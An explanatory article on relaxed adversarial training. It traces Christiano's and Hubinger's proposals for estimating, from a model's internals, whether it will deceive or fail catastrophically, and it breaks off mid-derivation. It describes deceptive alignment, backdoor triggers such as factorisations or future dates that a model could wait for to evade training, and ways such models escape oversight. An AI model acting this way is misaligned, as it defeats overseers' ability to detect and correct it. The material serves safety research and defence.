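# Relaxed adversarial training: using a model's internals to estimate whether it will deceive or fail catastrophically

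## Background: why ordinary testing cannot rule out a rare catastrophe

Relaxed adversarial training is a proposal for making an AI system safe in situations that its developers cannot create in advance. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly and trains the bad behaviour away. In the relaxed version, the search can produce something less specific than an actual input, such as a description of a situation or a change to the numbers inside the model. An overseer (a person, another model, or both) then estimates the probability that the model would do something catastrophic, using transparency tools, which read or alter the model's internal computation to learn what it is doing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea in posts in 2018 and 2019. Evan Hubinger, working at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, formalised it further in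 *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

### Average case and worst case

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it until its average error over many examples is small. If this works, the model has good average-case performance, meaning that it does well on most inputs like those in its training data. Its worst-case performance is its behaviour on whichever input produces the worst result, however unusual that input may be. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a model that does well on average can still produce very bad outputs on very rare inputs. Rare inputs can become common when circumstances change or when people search for them, as they do when writing "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a language model's refusals.

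For much of what people do with AI, only average performance matters. Christiano's 2021 post *low stakes alignment* defines the stakes as low when no handful of decisions matters much and only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. The developers can then let the model make mistakes, collect the data and retrain it before the damage adds up. His formal version multiplies the most harm a single decision can do by the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. If the product is small compared with everything at stake, the total shortfall relative to a well-behaved model should grow only with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The mathematics is solid for a simple class of training problems, but for neural networks Christiano offers a plausibility argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based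 on debate* (2025), which builds an argument for the safety of a system trained through debate, suggests that such training might suffice where a small number of mistakes is tolerable and training continues during use.

Low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous, and Christiano grants that a world could deteriorate through many small steps that nobody understands. But the retraining argument fails once a single decision can do irreversible harm. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call this the high-stakes regime. Good average performance is not reassuring there, because a single catastrophic failure barely changes the average.

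Christiano and Hubinger require only that the model's behaviour always be acceptable, meaning never catastrophic, because demanding excellent work on every possible input would be hopeless. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Hubinger's post adopts two conditions from Christiano for a good notion of acceptability: a model that is always acceptable and performs well on average should satisfy us, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard training problem much harder. The second condition is a hope about how training will turn out, and the definition does not guarantee it.

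### What sampling misses

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in 10 million, and its developers test it on 100,000 inputs like those it will receive in use. If the model fails independently on each input with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ inputs is $1-(1-p)^n$. The developers therefore have only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure in testing. If they release the model and people use it a billion times, at least one failure is almost certain, and the expected number is about 100.

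Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write that low-probability events can become "eventual certainties" at that scale.

A clean test record also doesn't let developers calculate how much danger remains. If a model has zero failures in 100,000 tests, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A rate just under that would mean about 30,000 failures in a billion uses. More generally, Wu and Hilton point out that when a failure is much rarer than one in $n$, a sample of $n$ inputs almost always yields an estimate of zero, which cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.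 Over a billion uses, the first means about a one-in-ten chance of disaster and the second a chance of one in a hundred billion.

Hubinger's post assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before testing. If testing then finds no failures, the probability of at least one failure in use is roughly the number of uses divided by the total number of tests and uses, or one half when there are as many tests as uses. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a model that we have other reasons to trust, but even under a more optimistic one, a clean record is reassuring only when tests far outnumber uses, which will never happen for a popular product. The odds improve considerably if the world can survive one failure and only several would be ruinous.

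This arithmetic assumes that the inputs in use resemble the inputs in testing. For the failures that matter most, they may not, and more testing would not help. In a 2025 essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, which give the system a real opportunity to go rogue and succeed. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, but they need the system to behave well on dangerous ones, and they cannot check this directly without taking the risk they want to rule out.

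Carlsmith does not think this problem is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon without rehearsing there first. He also points out that a system need not behave well on every conceivable dangerous input, only on those it will actually encounter. He thinks AI is harder for several further reasons. Evaluators may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad even on safe inputs, and they cannot stage some situations at all. They do not understand the system's internal workings, and the system may be trying to mislead them. Fewer inputs are also safe as systems grow more capable, because a more capable system has dangerous options in more situations.

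### The adversarial loop and the model that defeats it

The usual remedy for rare failures is to search for them deliberately through adversarial training, which Ziegler and colleagues summarize as "generate examples that cause your model to fail; train on them". An adversary, which may be a person, a search algorithm or a second model, looks for an input on which the model behaves badly. The developers add that input to the training data, penalize the bad response and update the model. The adversary then searches the updated model for failures, and the process repeats until the adversary finds none.

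Adversarial search is much more efficient than random testing because the adversary looks where failures are likely. A failure that random sampling would find once in 10 million tries might turn up in a few thousand directed ones. If the adversary found every bad input and training fixed them all, the model would behave acceptably everywhere. But when an adversary finds nothing, we can't tell whether no bad input exists or the adversary isn't good enough. Wu and Hilton note that protection transfers poorly between search methods, so a model trained to resist one may remain vulnerable to another. Carlsmith worries that each correction may cause trouble somewhere else, though he expects that a serious search would at least reveal this.

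Even a very good adversary may fail against a deceptive model, which behaves well in training in order to pursue a different aim later. The term "deceptive alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019); other writers, including Carlsmith, call it scheming. Training alters models that perform badly, so a model that has its own aim and understands its situation can protect that aim by performing well for as long as training lasts. How often ordinary training would produce such a model is an open question, but its test results would look like those of a model with no hidden aim.

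A deceptive model can wait to misbehave until it sees a sign that training is over, and it can use a sign that no adversary is able to forge. Hubinger's post takes an example from Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Nobody had found them when Hubinger wrote, but it was a fair guess that somebody one day would. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two primes, an adversary would have to factor the number to expose it, while the model can check the primes with one multiplication. Many more ordinary signs are also easier to check than to produce, such as a date later than anything in the training data or a convincing body of news about events that have not happened yet.

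A deceptive model that can't tell whether it has been released could misbehave at random, but so rarely that the first instance may come after release. To catch this through ordinary testing, developers would need enough samples for such a rare event to be likely to appear.

### Two questions for an overseer

An overseer who suspects deception may want to know whether the model as a whole is deceptive or liable to fail catastrophically. That would help the overseer decide whether to release it. Or the overseer may want to know whether the model is about to misbehave on the input it has just received, which bears on whether to block that one response.

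The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) treats these as static and dynamic detection and studies them using backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. An attacker usually plants it, whereas a deceptive model would acquire its trigger during ordinary training. Backdoors are a convenient stand-in for deception because experimenters can plant them and so know the right answer when they test a detector.

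ARC cites an earlier cryptographic result that an attacker can build a backdoor into a model that no feasible inspection of the model will detect, even with complete access to its internals. But the backdoor may be detectable on the input that triggers it. If the model is smooth enough, a defender who averages its answers over small random changes to that input can sometimes recover the normal answer and notice that it differs from the model's actual answer. It may therefore be possible to detect a model's deception as it happens, even when inspecting the model beforehand would not reveal it.

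ARC also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every efficient detector even at the moment they are triggered. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a carefully constructed backdoor. But researchers already struggle to understand trained networks, and ARC takes seriously the possibility that training could hide a backdoor by accident. To address this, ARC suggests monitoring the whole training process as well as the finished model.

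We can also ask how often a model will do something catastrophic across all the inputs it will meet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how one ARC researcher hopes to infer that rate from the algorithm the model has learned, without needing any samples of catastrophic behaviour. His working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what we have observed.

### Looking inside the model

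A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called its activations or latent state. In the small language models that Wu and Hilton studied, the last set of activations is a list of 512 numbers, which the network uses to score each of the 48,262 words and word fragments that could come next. Activations change with every input, while the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed.

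A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. The training data are activations from cases where researchers already know the answer, such as honest and dishonest statements. The probe's score on a new input is evidence about that input, but whether many such scores are enough to judge the model is a separate question.

Activation steering changes the activations that a probe only reads. Researchers add a chosen vector, a list of numbers of the right length, to the activations while the model runs, and see how its behaviour changes. If they could find a vector that made a model treat its training as over, they could test for deception without factoring anything. Carlsmith considers something similar: using transparency tools to induce "suitably convincing hallucinations" of a chance to go rogue. He thinks this might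 avoid some of the difficulty of fooling a clever system with staged evidence, but he would not count on it.

An overseer must also understand what these tools reveal, but the model may be more capable than any human who examines it. Amplification means making an overseer stronger than the model it judges, for example by letting a human call that same model many times. Carlsmith mentions running many copies of a trusted system, running it for longer, and breaking a task into pieces. He doubts how much such methods can achieve, and asks whether a giant team of average crowdworkers could evaluate research in string theory.

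### The relaxation

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can describe an input without producing it. For example, it can specify "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without supplying the factors. Hubinger's post calls such a description a pseudo-input. In latent adversarial training, a later variant, the adversary perturbs the model's activations instead. Nobody can run a model on a description, so the overseer examines the model with transparency tools, then estimates how likely the situation is to arise in use and how likely the model would be to behave catastrophically if it did. The developers then train the model to lower the combined estimate. Relaxing the attack makes the adversary's task far easier but the overseer's far harder. Anyone can confirm a concrete bad input by running the model on it, but the estimate depends on how well the overseer understands the model,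 and a deceptive model has a strong incentive to undermine that understanding.

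## 2018 to 2019: From bad inputs to descriptions of bad inputs

Christiano set out the ideas behind the relaxation in *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, a February 2018 post. He did not claim its ideas were new, and he wrote as an outsider to the fields it covers, mainly to explain why he had hope. He also thought the difficulty of controlling worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons "prosaic" alignment might be impossible. He used the term to mean making AI systems safe when people build them with roughly today's machine-learning methods.

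### Malign and benign failures

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, explains that Christiano hoped to prevent only malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to the wrong goal. In a benign failure, a system behaves strangely in an unfamiliar situation but does not systematically work against what people value. For example, a delivery robot fails benignly if it drives in circles during its first snowfall, and malignly if it detects that it is unobserved and disables its off switch.

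The line is not always sharp. Suppose developers build a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may pick a strategy precisely because it exploits the error. The error itself looks like an honest mistake, but the system is then using a great deal of intelligence against the person. Christiano hoped to sharpen the line by training systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and help people stay in control of them, rather than to find the best possible action. He called this hope highly speculative.

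Shah concludes that corrigibility is the real target, because he expects even a fairly weak corrigible system to know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. He also shows why an overseer can't define catastrophe by outcomes alone. In a companion post, *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano imagines an oracle that labels any record of a system's observations and actions as catastrophic or not. With unlimited computing power, developers could run the system in every possible environment, train away any behavior the oracle labels catastrophic, and repeat until none is left. But if the oracle looks only at what happens, every system would fail, because any event it considers catastrophic will happen in some environment whatever the system does. Either the developers must limit what environments can do, or the oracle must also judge the system's actions by whether their harm was foreseeable.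 *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of reading notes on Christiano's posts, gives the example of an alien invasion, which counts against an AI system only if the system invited the aliens.

### Three families of technique

Christiano assumes an overseer significantly smarter than the model, which he hopes amplification will supply. He thinks earlier researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model much smarter than its overseer. A strong overseer who sees an input together with the model's output can plausibly recognise a malign failure. This gives developers the concrete goal of training a model that never gives an output this overseer would call catastrophic. Christiano considers adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to reach it.

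He worries that, in adversarial training, the world amounts to a more thorough search for failures than any adversary can run. He supposes, for illustration, that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year-long search would then reach the 24th failure, and a search a thousand times longer would find only about ten more. If the world is many times more complex than the training process, people will run into kinds of failure that the adversary never reached.

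*low vs high stakes alignment* records two of Christiano's suggestions for making the adversary's job easier: amplify the adversary, or let it alter the model's activations "in some reasonable way" and see whether a catastrophe follows. The alterations have to be reasonable because enough interference could make any model misbehave. The case for amplifying the adversary, according to the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, is that an adversary should be more capable than the system it attacks if it is to find every situation in which that system is incorrigible. The review suggests creating such an adversary through iterated amplification or debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

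The goal of verification is to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. Such proofs take a lot of computation to find for large networks, but Christiano didn't think this clearly ruled out verification if developers train the network to be easy to verify and the property holds with room to spare. He saw specification as a bigger problem, because a proof requires an exact statement of the property, and nobody can write down exactly what counts as a catastrophe.

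He offered three partial answers. First, developers could train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. They would need it only during verification, so it could be slow and reliable, and verification would transfer its reliability to a fast model. Second, they could start from a small model they trust, amplify it into a stronger overseer, verify the next model against that overseer, and repeat. The first model would still need a guarantee from somewhere else, though it might have to handle only a narrow range of questions. Third, they could do without a specification, and the relaxation grew out of this idea.

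### Verification as a search with more attacks allowed

Christiano starts by observing that an adversary and a proof of safety both concern whether any bad input exists. The adversary tries to find one. The most direct way to prove that none exists is to check every input, but an input of only 100 binary digits has $2^{100}$ possible values, or about $10^{30}$.

Verification gets around this by letting the adversary use attacks that are not real inputs. One common method computes a range for each number inside the network, then lets the adversary choose any combination of values within those ranges. Most of these combinations don't correspond to any input, but finding bounds on the worst of them takes little more work than running the network. If even the worst combination is harmless, so is every real input.

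The drawback is false alarms. Take a network whose input $x$ is either 0 or 1 and which computes two numbers, $a = x$ and $b = 1 - x$. Suppose its behaviour is dangerous only when $a + b$ exceeds 1.5. On real inputs the sum is always 1, so the network is safe. An adversary free to choose $a$ and $b$ separately can still succeed by setting both to 1, although no real input produces those values. The developers must then either reject a safe network or train it until it also withstands impossible attacks.

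Christiano's examples come from formal proof systems. In first-order logic, the adversary wins if it can describe an imaginary world that fits the axioms and contains an attack. In "sum of squares" proofs, the adversary can instead offer a pseudodistribution, an object that passes some of the tests for a probability distribution over attacks without being one.

Christiano then proposed doing the same with an overseer in place of a formal specification. The method starts with something that can recognise a catastrophe, extends it to judge attacks from the larger set as well, and trains an adversary against it. If the adversary found nothing, that would no longer be a proof in the strict sense, and Christiano said only that the result would have a subtle statistical interpretation. Shah could think of ways to use a catastrophe-checker but did not understand the method Christiano had in mind.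 The proposal also did not specify what an attack that isn't an input would look like when the judge is a person helped by AI. Christiano filled this large gap the following year with pseudo-inputs.

### Machinery that training has exercised

The 2018 post also gives a reason to expect that an overseer could predict a malign failure by looking inside the model. By definition, such a failure uses the model's intelligence. Gradient descent produces that intelligence by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce error on the training data, so a part of the network that did nothing during training received no useful adjustment and can't be doing anything clever. A malign failure must therefore rely on machinery that produced good behaviour during training but will produce bad behaviour under other conditions. Christiano concludes that the model must, in some sense, be "testing those conditions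 during training".

If he is right, the overseer's task is much smaller. The overseer can watch what the network does on the training data instead of working out everything its weights could do on any input. This reasoning doesn't help with benign failures, since a robot can be confused by snow without having any machinery dedicated to being confused. It also doesn't apply to models built by hand, whose dangerous parts could stay inactive until they were needed.

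Christiano illustrates the argument with a story he admits is strange. Suppose aliens simulated human evolution to produce a mathematician. They take humans out of the simulation and train them to solve alien mathematics problems. The humans they test solve the problems faithfully, especially after the aliens spend a few generations removing those who don't. The aliens might conclude that humans simply do mathematics when asked. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

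The story supports part of the argument well. The prisoners work because they are threatened with death, and they think about that threat as they work, so the aliens could find it on an ordinary day without staging an escape. The prisoners also use their ability to plan every day. But they don't have to be checking for an escape route during training. Some surely would be, but others might never have thought of escaping until the morning they found the door open, and then worked out what to do on the spot. They would have used their general intelligence throughout training without ever checking for the condition that set off their misbehaviour. Looking inside these prisoners' heads the day before would have revealed fear and a capacity for planning, and the aliens would have had to predict the escape from those.

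Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the equivalent in a trained model under the name "suboptimality alignment". The model isn't deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Its overseer can't find a deceptive plan because the model hasn't made one. So Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect the *ability* to misbehave intelligently to be visible on training data, but a weaker reason to expect the trigger to be visible there. The argument also doesn't establish that the overseer would recognise either. Planning a theft and planning a delivery may use the same machinery, and a tiny difference may decide which one the model does.

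Christiano himself warned that the subject was subtle and that imprecise reasoning could easily go wrong. *low vs high stakes alignment* asks "Do I really buy the above claim?" and suggests that finding out would be very important. Whether the claim holds depends on how gradient descent builds networks in practice, so argument alone can't settle it.

An overseer who finds a malign failure this way still has to fix it. Christiano suggested creating training data that targets the failure, but warned that repeating this could leave only the failures the overseer can't understand.

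### Shah's doubts

In the comments on the post, Shah raised doubts about all three families of technique, and Christiano answered some of them. An adversary has to find every way a system could fail, because a single missed failure could be enough for a catastrophe. Shah thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information would find them all. But he saw no way for the developers to know that it had, and so no way to make a strong argument that the system was safe.

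Shah and Christiano disagreed about how many resources verification would need. Shah pointed out that most verification methods can consult the specification freely and with few resources, whereas here every consultation means asking an overseer that uses many. Christiano replied that the relevant comparison is with the resources needed to run the model. If consulting the specification takes somewhat more than running the model, verification should need only somewhat more resources. Shah then objected instead that a guarantee about the worst case might need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that the gap would widen as the environment grew more complex.

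Christiano thought this depended on the property. Verifying safety may add little effort if avoiding catastrophe is easy and the useful work is hard enough to take up nearly all of the model's capacity. Avoiding catastrophe is easy in this sense if a random model already does it, or if any given model has a close neighbour that does. Shah accepted that his objection was not a clear obstruction. Neither had evidence about whether real systems would meet these conditions, and a random model may avoid catastrophe only because it can't do much.

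Shah also expected transparency tools to add some safety but not to guarantee it, because nobody can show that they reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. He had first read the exercised-machinery argument as assuming that a model can't behave intelligently outside its training data, which he was not confident about. Christiano explained that he didn't assume this. In his view, a model may be very clever in situations it has never met, but the parts that make it clever must have done something in training, because training is what made them clever. Shah found the argument clearer after this. The clarification doesn't resolve his doubt about guarantees, though, because that doubt didn't depend on the misreading.

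### The model that waits for a factorisation

Christiano's updated version of the post, *Worst-case guarantees*, sets out the two conditions on acceptability that Hubinger's post adopts. The first is that acceptable behaviour plus good average performance should be enough. The second is that acceptable behaviour should not be much harder to train. These conditions are in tension. If developers count almost everything as acceptable, the second condition is easy to meet, but a model could meet their standard and still be a disaster. If they count only excellent decisions as acceptable, the first condition holds but the second fails.

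The second condition turns Christiano's reply to Shah into a requirement for a property that many models have on all inputs, so that training can search among those models for one that is also useful. Hubinger suggests corrigibility and non-deception as candidates. Corrigibility might suit because, according to the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, it seems not to depend on the field in which people use the system. An overseer might check it in much the same way for a system that writes software and one that manages a power grid.

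In *Worst-case guarantees*, Christiano also uses the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that understanding a model is different from being able to attack it. An adversary with perfect transparency tools could read the rule from the network and know exactly what the model would do and when. It would still fail in ordinary adversarial training, because it couldn't write the input that triggers the misbehavior. The developers would then be unable to train against the misbehavior, even though they had the evidence they needed.

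*low vs high stakes alignment* suggests a less silly trigger, a blockchain of a certain length. Adding each block to a blockchain, which is a shared ledger, can take a great deal of computing, so the world might build one of the required length by 2030 although no adversary could produce it sooner. The notes also explain why penalising a model for such a rule would be fair. If a model contains an instruction to kill everyone on receiving the solution to a particular logic puzzle, its developers can fairly object to the instruction without being able to solve the puzzle.

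### Which descriptions are fair

Christiano therefore let the adversary provide a pseudo-input instead of a specific input. A pseudo-input is a condition that an input either meets or fails, and the overseer has to decide whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that meet it.

Hubinger's post quotes two requirements that Christiano placed on pseudo-inputs. First, it must remain "easy enough" for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them, which protects good models from unfair attacks. Second, if a model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to easily find such a pseudo-input, so that bad models get caught. Allowing more kinds of description makes the second requirement easier to meet but the first harder, just as allowing more attacks in formal verification shortens the proof but raises more false alarms.

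Christiano allows descriptions such as "an input that contains X", where X might be a pair of prime factors, a date or a news report. These descriptions don't specify how the model responds, so a good model can receive the factors of RSA-2048 and still behave acceptably. He rules out "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone" because that description already includes the bad behaviour. An overseer who takes it at face value would conclude that any model, good or bad, would behave unacceptably on these inputs. Training against it would penalise all models equally and teach them nothing.

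Some descriptions lie between these two. "An input that convinces the model that nobody can correct it any more" refers to the model's beliefs, so it doesn't have the simple form of an input that contains X. It still looks like a fair attack by Christiano's first requirement, because a good model could believe this and behave acceptably, while a deceptive model might well fail. "An input that convinces the model that killing everyone is right" looks unfair, or nearly so, since a model that acts on its convictions is bound to fail. Fairness depends on whether a good model has some way to meet the description and still behave well.

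An adversary might also describe an input that can't exist. Developers could require it to show that at least one input fits its description. It could do this for an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, because mathematicians know that the number isn't prime. It couldn't do this for "an input that contains a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis", an unsolved conjecture that may be false. Hubinger's post gives this as a case that would defeat any such rule. A deceptive model could use the proof as its trigger and escape the penalty. Without the rule, developers will sometimes penalise a model for what it would do in an impossible situation. This should have little effect on a good model, since it has no reason to behave catastrophically on seeing a mathematical proof.

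Christiano's second requirement is harder to meet, because the adversary has to name the right condition from endlessly many possibilities. The exercised-machinery argument helps somewhat. A model triggered by a factorisation already has a fixed condition and, if Christiano is right, checks for it on every training input and finds it unmet. An adversary that can read that check can turn it into a pseudo-input without guessing. But a model that will become deceptive only after more reasoning has no such check to read, so the adversary would have to work out for itself what might make the model deceptive.

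Hubinger kept pseudo-inputs but doubted that developers could easily build the distinction between fair and unfair descriptions into a training procedure. A yes-or-no judgment of fairness also treats a trigger that will almost certainly occur the same as one that almost certainly won't, so he replaced it with an estimate of how likely the trigger is to occur.

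## 2019: Turning the idea into an estimated probability of failure

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns the yes-or-no verdict in Christiano's version into a number that training can reduce. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the aim its developers trained it for.

### An overseer built from the model

The model $M$ takes an input $x$ from a set $X$ and returns an output, which can be a sentence in ordinary language. Hubinger lets $X$ include any question somebody might want to ask, so people can ask $M$ about itself.

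The overseer is an amplified version of the model, written $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines it as a human who answers a question with access to $M$. To judge whether $M$ would ever leak a bank customer's password, for example, the human might ask one copy of $M$ to list the situations in which it handles passwords, ask other copies to explain what the transparency tools show in each situation, and then weigh the answers. To save human time, $M$ can answer some questions in the human's place, for instance those on which it is confident.

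In the simplest version, the developers also train $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. The overseer improves as $M$ does, because the human has a better model to consult. The 2019 post also allows other methods, such as basing the overseer on debate.

This arrangement is risky because a deceptive $M$ would be helping to judge itself. The formulas below assume that the overseer gives its honest best estimate, and they don't address whether it would.

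### The yes-or-no penalty

The adversary, $\mathrm{Adv}(M)$, is the overseer when asked to find a pseudo-input on which $M$ is especially likely to do something unacceptable. The pseudo-input is a description, $\alpha$. For any actual input $x$, $\alpha(x)$ is true if $x$ fits the description and false otherwise.

The checker, $C$, is the overseer answering a second question: is $M$ unacceptable on $\alpha$? It returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The penalty is the checker's verdict on whatever the adversary proposed:

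$$L_M = C(M, \mathrm{Adv}(M)).$$

The developers add this penalty to the error that training already reduces. Suppose the adversary proposes the description "any input dated 2030", and the overseer finds a part of the network that checks whether the date is 2030 and, if so, switches off the model's refusals. The checker returns 1. Training then alters $M$ until the checker returns 0, and the adversary looks for another description.

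This version still needs a way to exclude unfair descriptions, and it ignores how likely the model is to encounter an input that matches a description. The verdict is also all or nothing, so a model that misbehaves on one matching input in twenty may get the same penalty as one that misbehaves on all of them, and training doesn't reward partial progress.

### Two estimates multiplied together

Hubinger's second penalty multiplies two of the overseer's estimates: how likely an input is to fit the description, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. If $x$ is a random input from the deployment distribution (the inputs the model will meet in use, with their probabilities), and $C(M,x)$ now means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$, the penalty is

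$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x)\big), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{Adv}(M).$$

The subscript in $P_M$ is a reminder that these are $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$'s estimates.

Here is an invented example. An adversary is choosing between two descriptions of inputs that might set off a model. The overseer thinks an input has a 0.0001 chance of containing the factors of RSA-2048 and that the model would behave catastrophically on 90% of such inputs. It thinks an input has a 0.2 chance of being dated 2030 and that the model would behave catastrophically on 1% of those. The products are

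$$0.0001 \times 0.9 = 0.00009 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002.$$

The date is the adversary's better choice because its product is about 22 times larger, although the model is far more dangerous when its input contains the factors. A yes-or-no checker might well have rejected the model over the factors instead and passed it on the date. If training then cuts the failure rate on inputs dated 2030 from 1% to 0.01%, the product for the date falls to 0.00002, and the factors become the adversary's best choice.

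The multiplication also keeps unfair descriptions from adding much to the penalty. An adversary can propose "an input that would make any model want to kill everyone", but if the overseer thinks such an input will almost never turn up, the penalty is close to zero. The overseer can likewise lower its estimate for an input that may not exist at all. In Hubinger's 2020 overview, the developers train the model to do its ordinary task and to lower the overseer's estimate of catastrophe at the same time. If the ordinary task is to win the overseer's approval, one approval score can cover both.

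### Why the product is a lower bound

Multiplying the chance that an input fits a description by the chance of failure given that it fits yields the chance that both happen. That can't be more than the chance of failure overall:

$$P(\alpha)\,P(C\mid\alpha) = P(\alpha \text{ and } C) \le P(C).$$

If the overseer's estimates are accurate, every description the adversary proposes gives a lower bound on the model's true probability of failure. In the example, the model must fail on at least 0.2% of inputs. The bound leaves out failures on inputs that don't fit the description. If the overseer's estimates are wrong, the product may be above or below the true probability.

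The best product equals the true probability if and only if the description that gives it covers every failure, apart from failures with probability zero, even if it also covers many harmless inputs. A footnote in Hubinger's post states a stricter condition, that some description must pick out exactly the inputs on which the model fails, but a commenter pointed out that this isn't necessary. For example, every input fits the description "any input at all", so the first probability is 1, the second is the overall chance of failure, and their product is the true probability.

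A narrow description can therefore miss most of the risk. Suppose a model has 1,000 triggers, each with a 0.00001 chance of arising and setting off a catastrophe, and no two ever arise together. The model's true failure probability is 0.01, but the best description of a single trigger gives an estimate of only 0.00001. The adversary could capture the full 0.01 by joining all the triggers with "or", but the overseer would then have to assess a description with 1,000 parts.

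Even if broad descriptions give the right answer, an adversary can help by proposing narrower ones, which give the overseer something to look for, such as a part of the network that reads dates. Without a narrower description, the estimate is no easier than asking the overseer directly for the probability that $M$ fails in use. Proposing "an input on which $M$ is unacceptable" gives the same result, because failure is then certain given the description and the overseer still has to estimate how often such inputs arise.

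Hubinger gives two reasons for keeping the adversary. Developers can restrict it to kinds of description that an overseer can easily check, and they can train it by rewarding it for descriptions on which the overseer expects $M$ to fail. But his suggested reward is the probability of failure given the description, without the probability that the description comes true. In the example above, the adversary would get a higher reward for the factors (0.9) than for the date (0.01). Rewarding the product of the two probabilities would avoid this.

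Developers could also build the adversary as a separate system, but then they would need some assurance that the adversary was safe. Hubinger suggests limiting it to proving theorems of the form "if $\alpha$ holds, there is an input on which $M$ is unacceptable", and rewarding it for choosing assumptions that the overseer finds likely. Such a narrow system might never get enough information about the world to learn to deceive anyone.

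### What the probabilities refer to

The penalty concerns the risk of catastrophe on one random input, which can be tiny even when at least one catastrophe is likely over many inputs. Suppose the factors of RSA-2048 appear in one input out of a billion, and the model behaves catastrophically on 90% of the inputs that contain them. The chance of catastrophe on a random input is then less than one in a billion, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over a billion independent inputs is about 59%.

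Hubinger's post offers an alternative formula for this case, based on whether any input in a definite collection of deployment inputs fits the description. Its second part is the probability that some input satisfies "if it fits the description, the model fails on it". This needs correcting, because an if-then statement in logic is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any harmless input that doesn't fit the description would satisfy it. The overseer should instead estimate the probability that the model fails on at least one fitting input, given that at least one occurs.

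Hubinger also notes that probabilities are awkward for mathematical facts, which are already true or false. He suggests asking the overseer for the break-even price of a bet. The bet pays \$1 if $A$ and $B$ are both true, and the buyer gets the price back if $B$ is false. If the price is $q$, the bet breaks even when

$$q = P(A\text{ and }B) + q\,\big(1-P(B)\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(B)}.$$

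That is the probability of $A$ given $B$. In the example, a bet that the model will fail on an input, given that the input is dated 2030, is worth one cent. But a bet whose condition is never met always ends in a refund, so nobody will find out whether the overseer priced it well.

A more practical difficulty with the word "deployment" is that the inputs a model will meet depend on which model the developers release, because a powerful model changes the world around it. But which model they release depends on the training, and the training depends on the overseer's estimates of those inputs. A commenter on Hubinger's post worried that the estimates might become circular. If the overseer expects training to remove a problem, it may judge the problem unlikely to arise, which lowers the penalty and leaves the problem in place. The commenter suggested asking what would happen if the developers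 stopped training and released the current model today, a question that has a definite answer but is still hard to answer.

The same commenter wondered whether any human, even with powerful assistance, could judge behaviour in future worlds that nobody yet understands. Perhaps a model should count as acceptable only if it keeps responding properly to feedback after release, which would leave the overseer fewer judgments to make in advance. Hubinger's penalty treats all unacceptable actions as equally bad, but he notes that developers could weight them by severity and have the overseer estimate the expected harm.

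### Random failure

Hubinger tests the penalty against several hard cases, beginning with a model that has no plan and fails occasionally. No description of inputs will single out these failures, so the developers can judge the model only by its record. They then need to know how much reassurance a clean record provides.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model behaves acceptably on one step, meaning a single input and output. Assume that steps are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so $p$ is the same in training and in use, and once we know $p$, the result of one step doesn't help us predict another. Hubinger assumes that, before training, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

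A model with a given $p$ gets through $n$ training steps without a failure with probability $p^n$. After a clean run, the larger values of $p$ are therefore more plausible, in proportion to $p^n$. Multiplying by $n+1$ makes the total probability equal to 1. The model then behaves acceptably on all $m$ steps in use with probability

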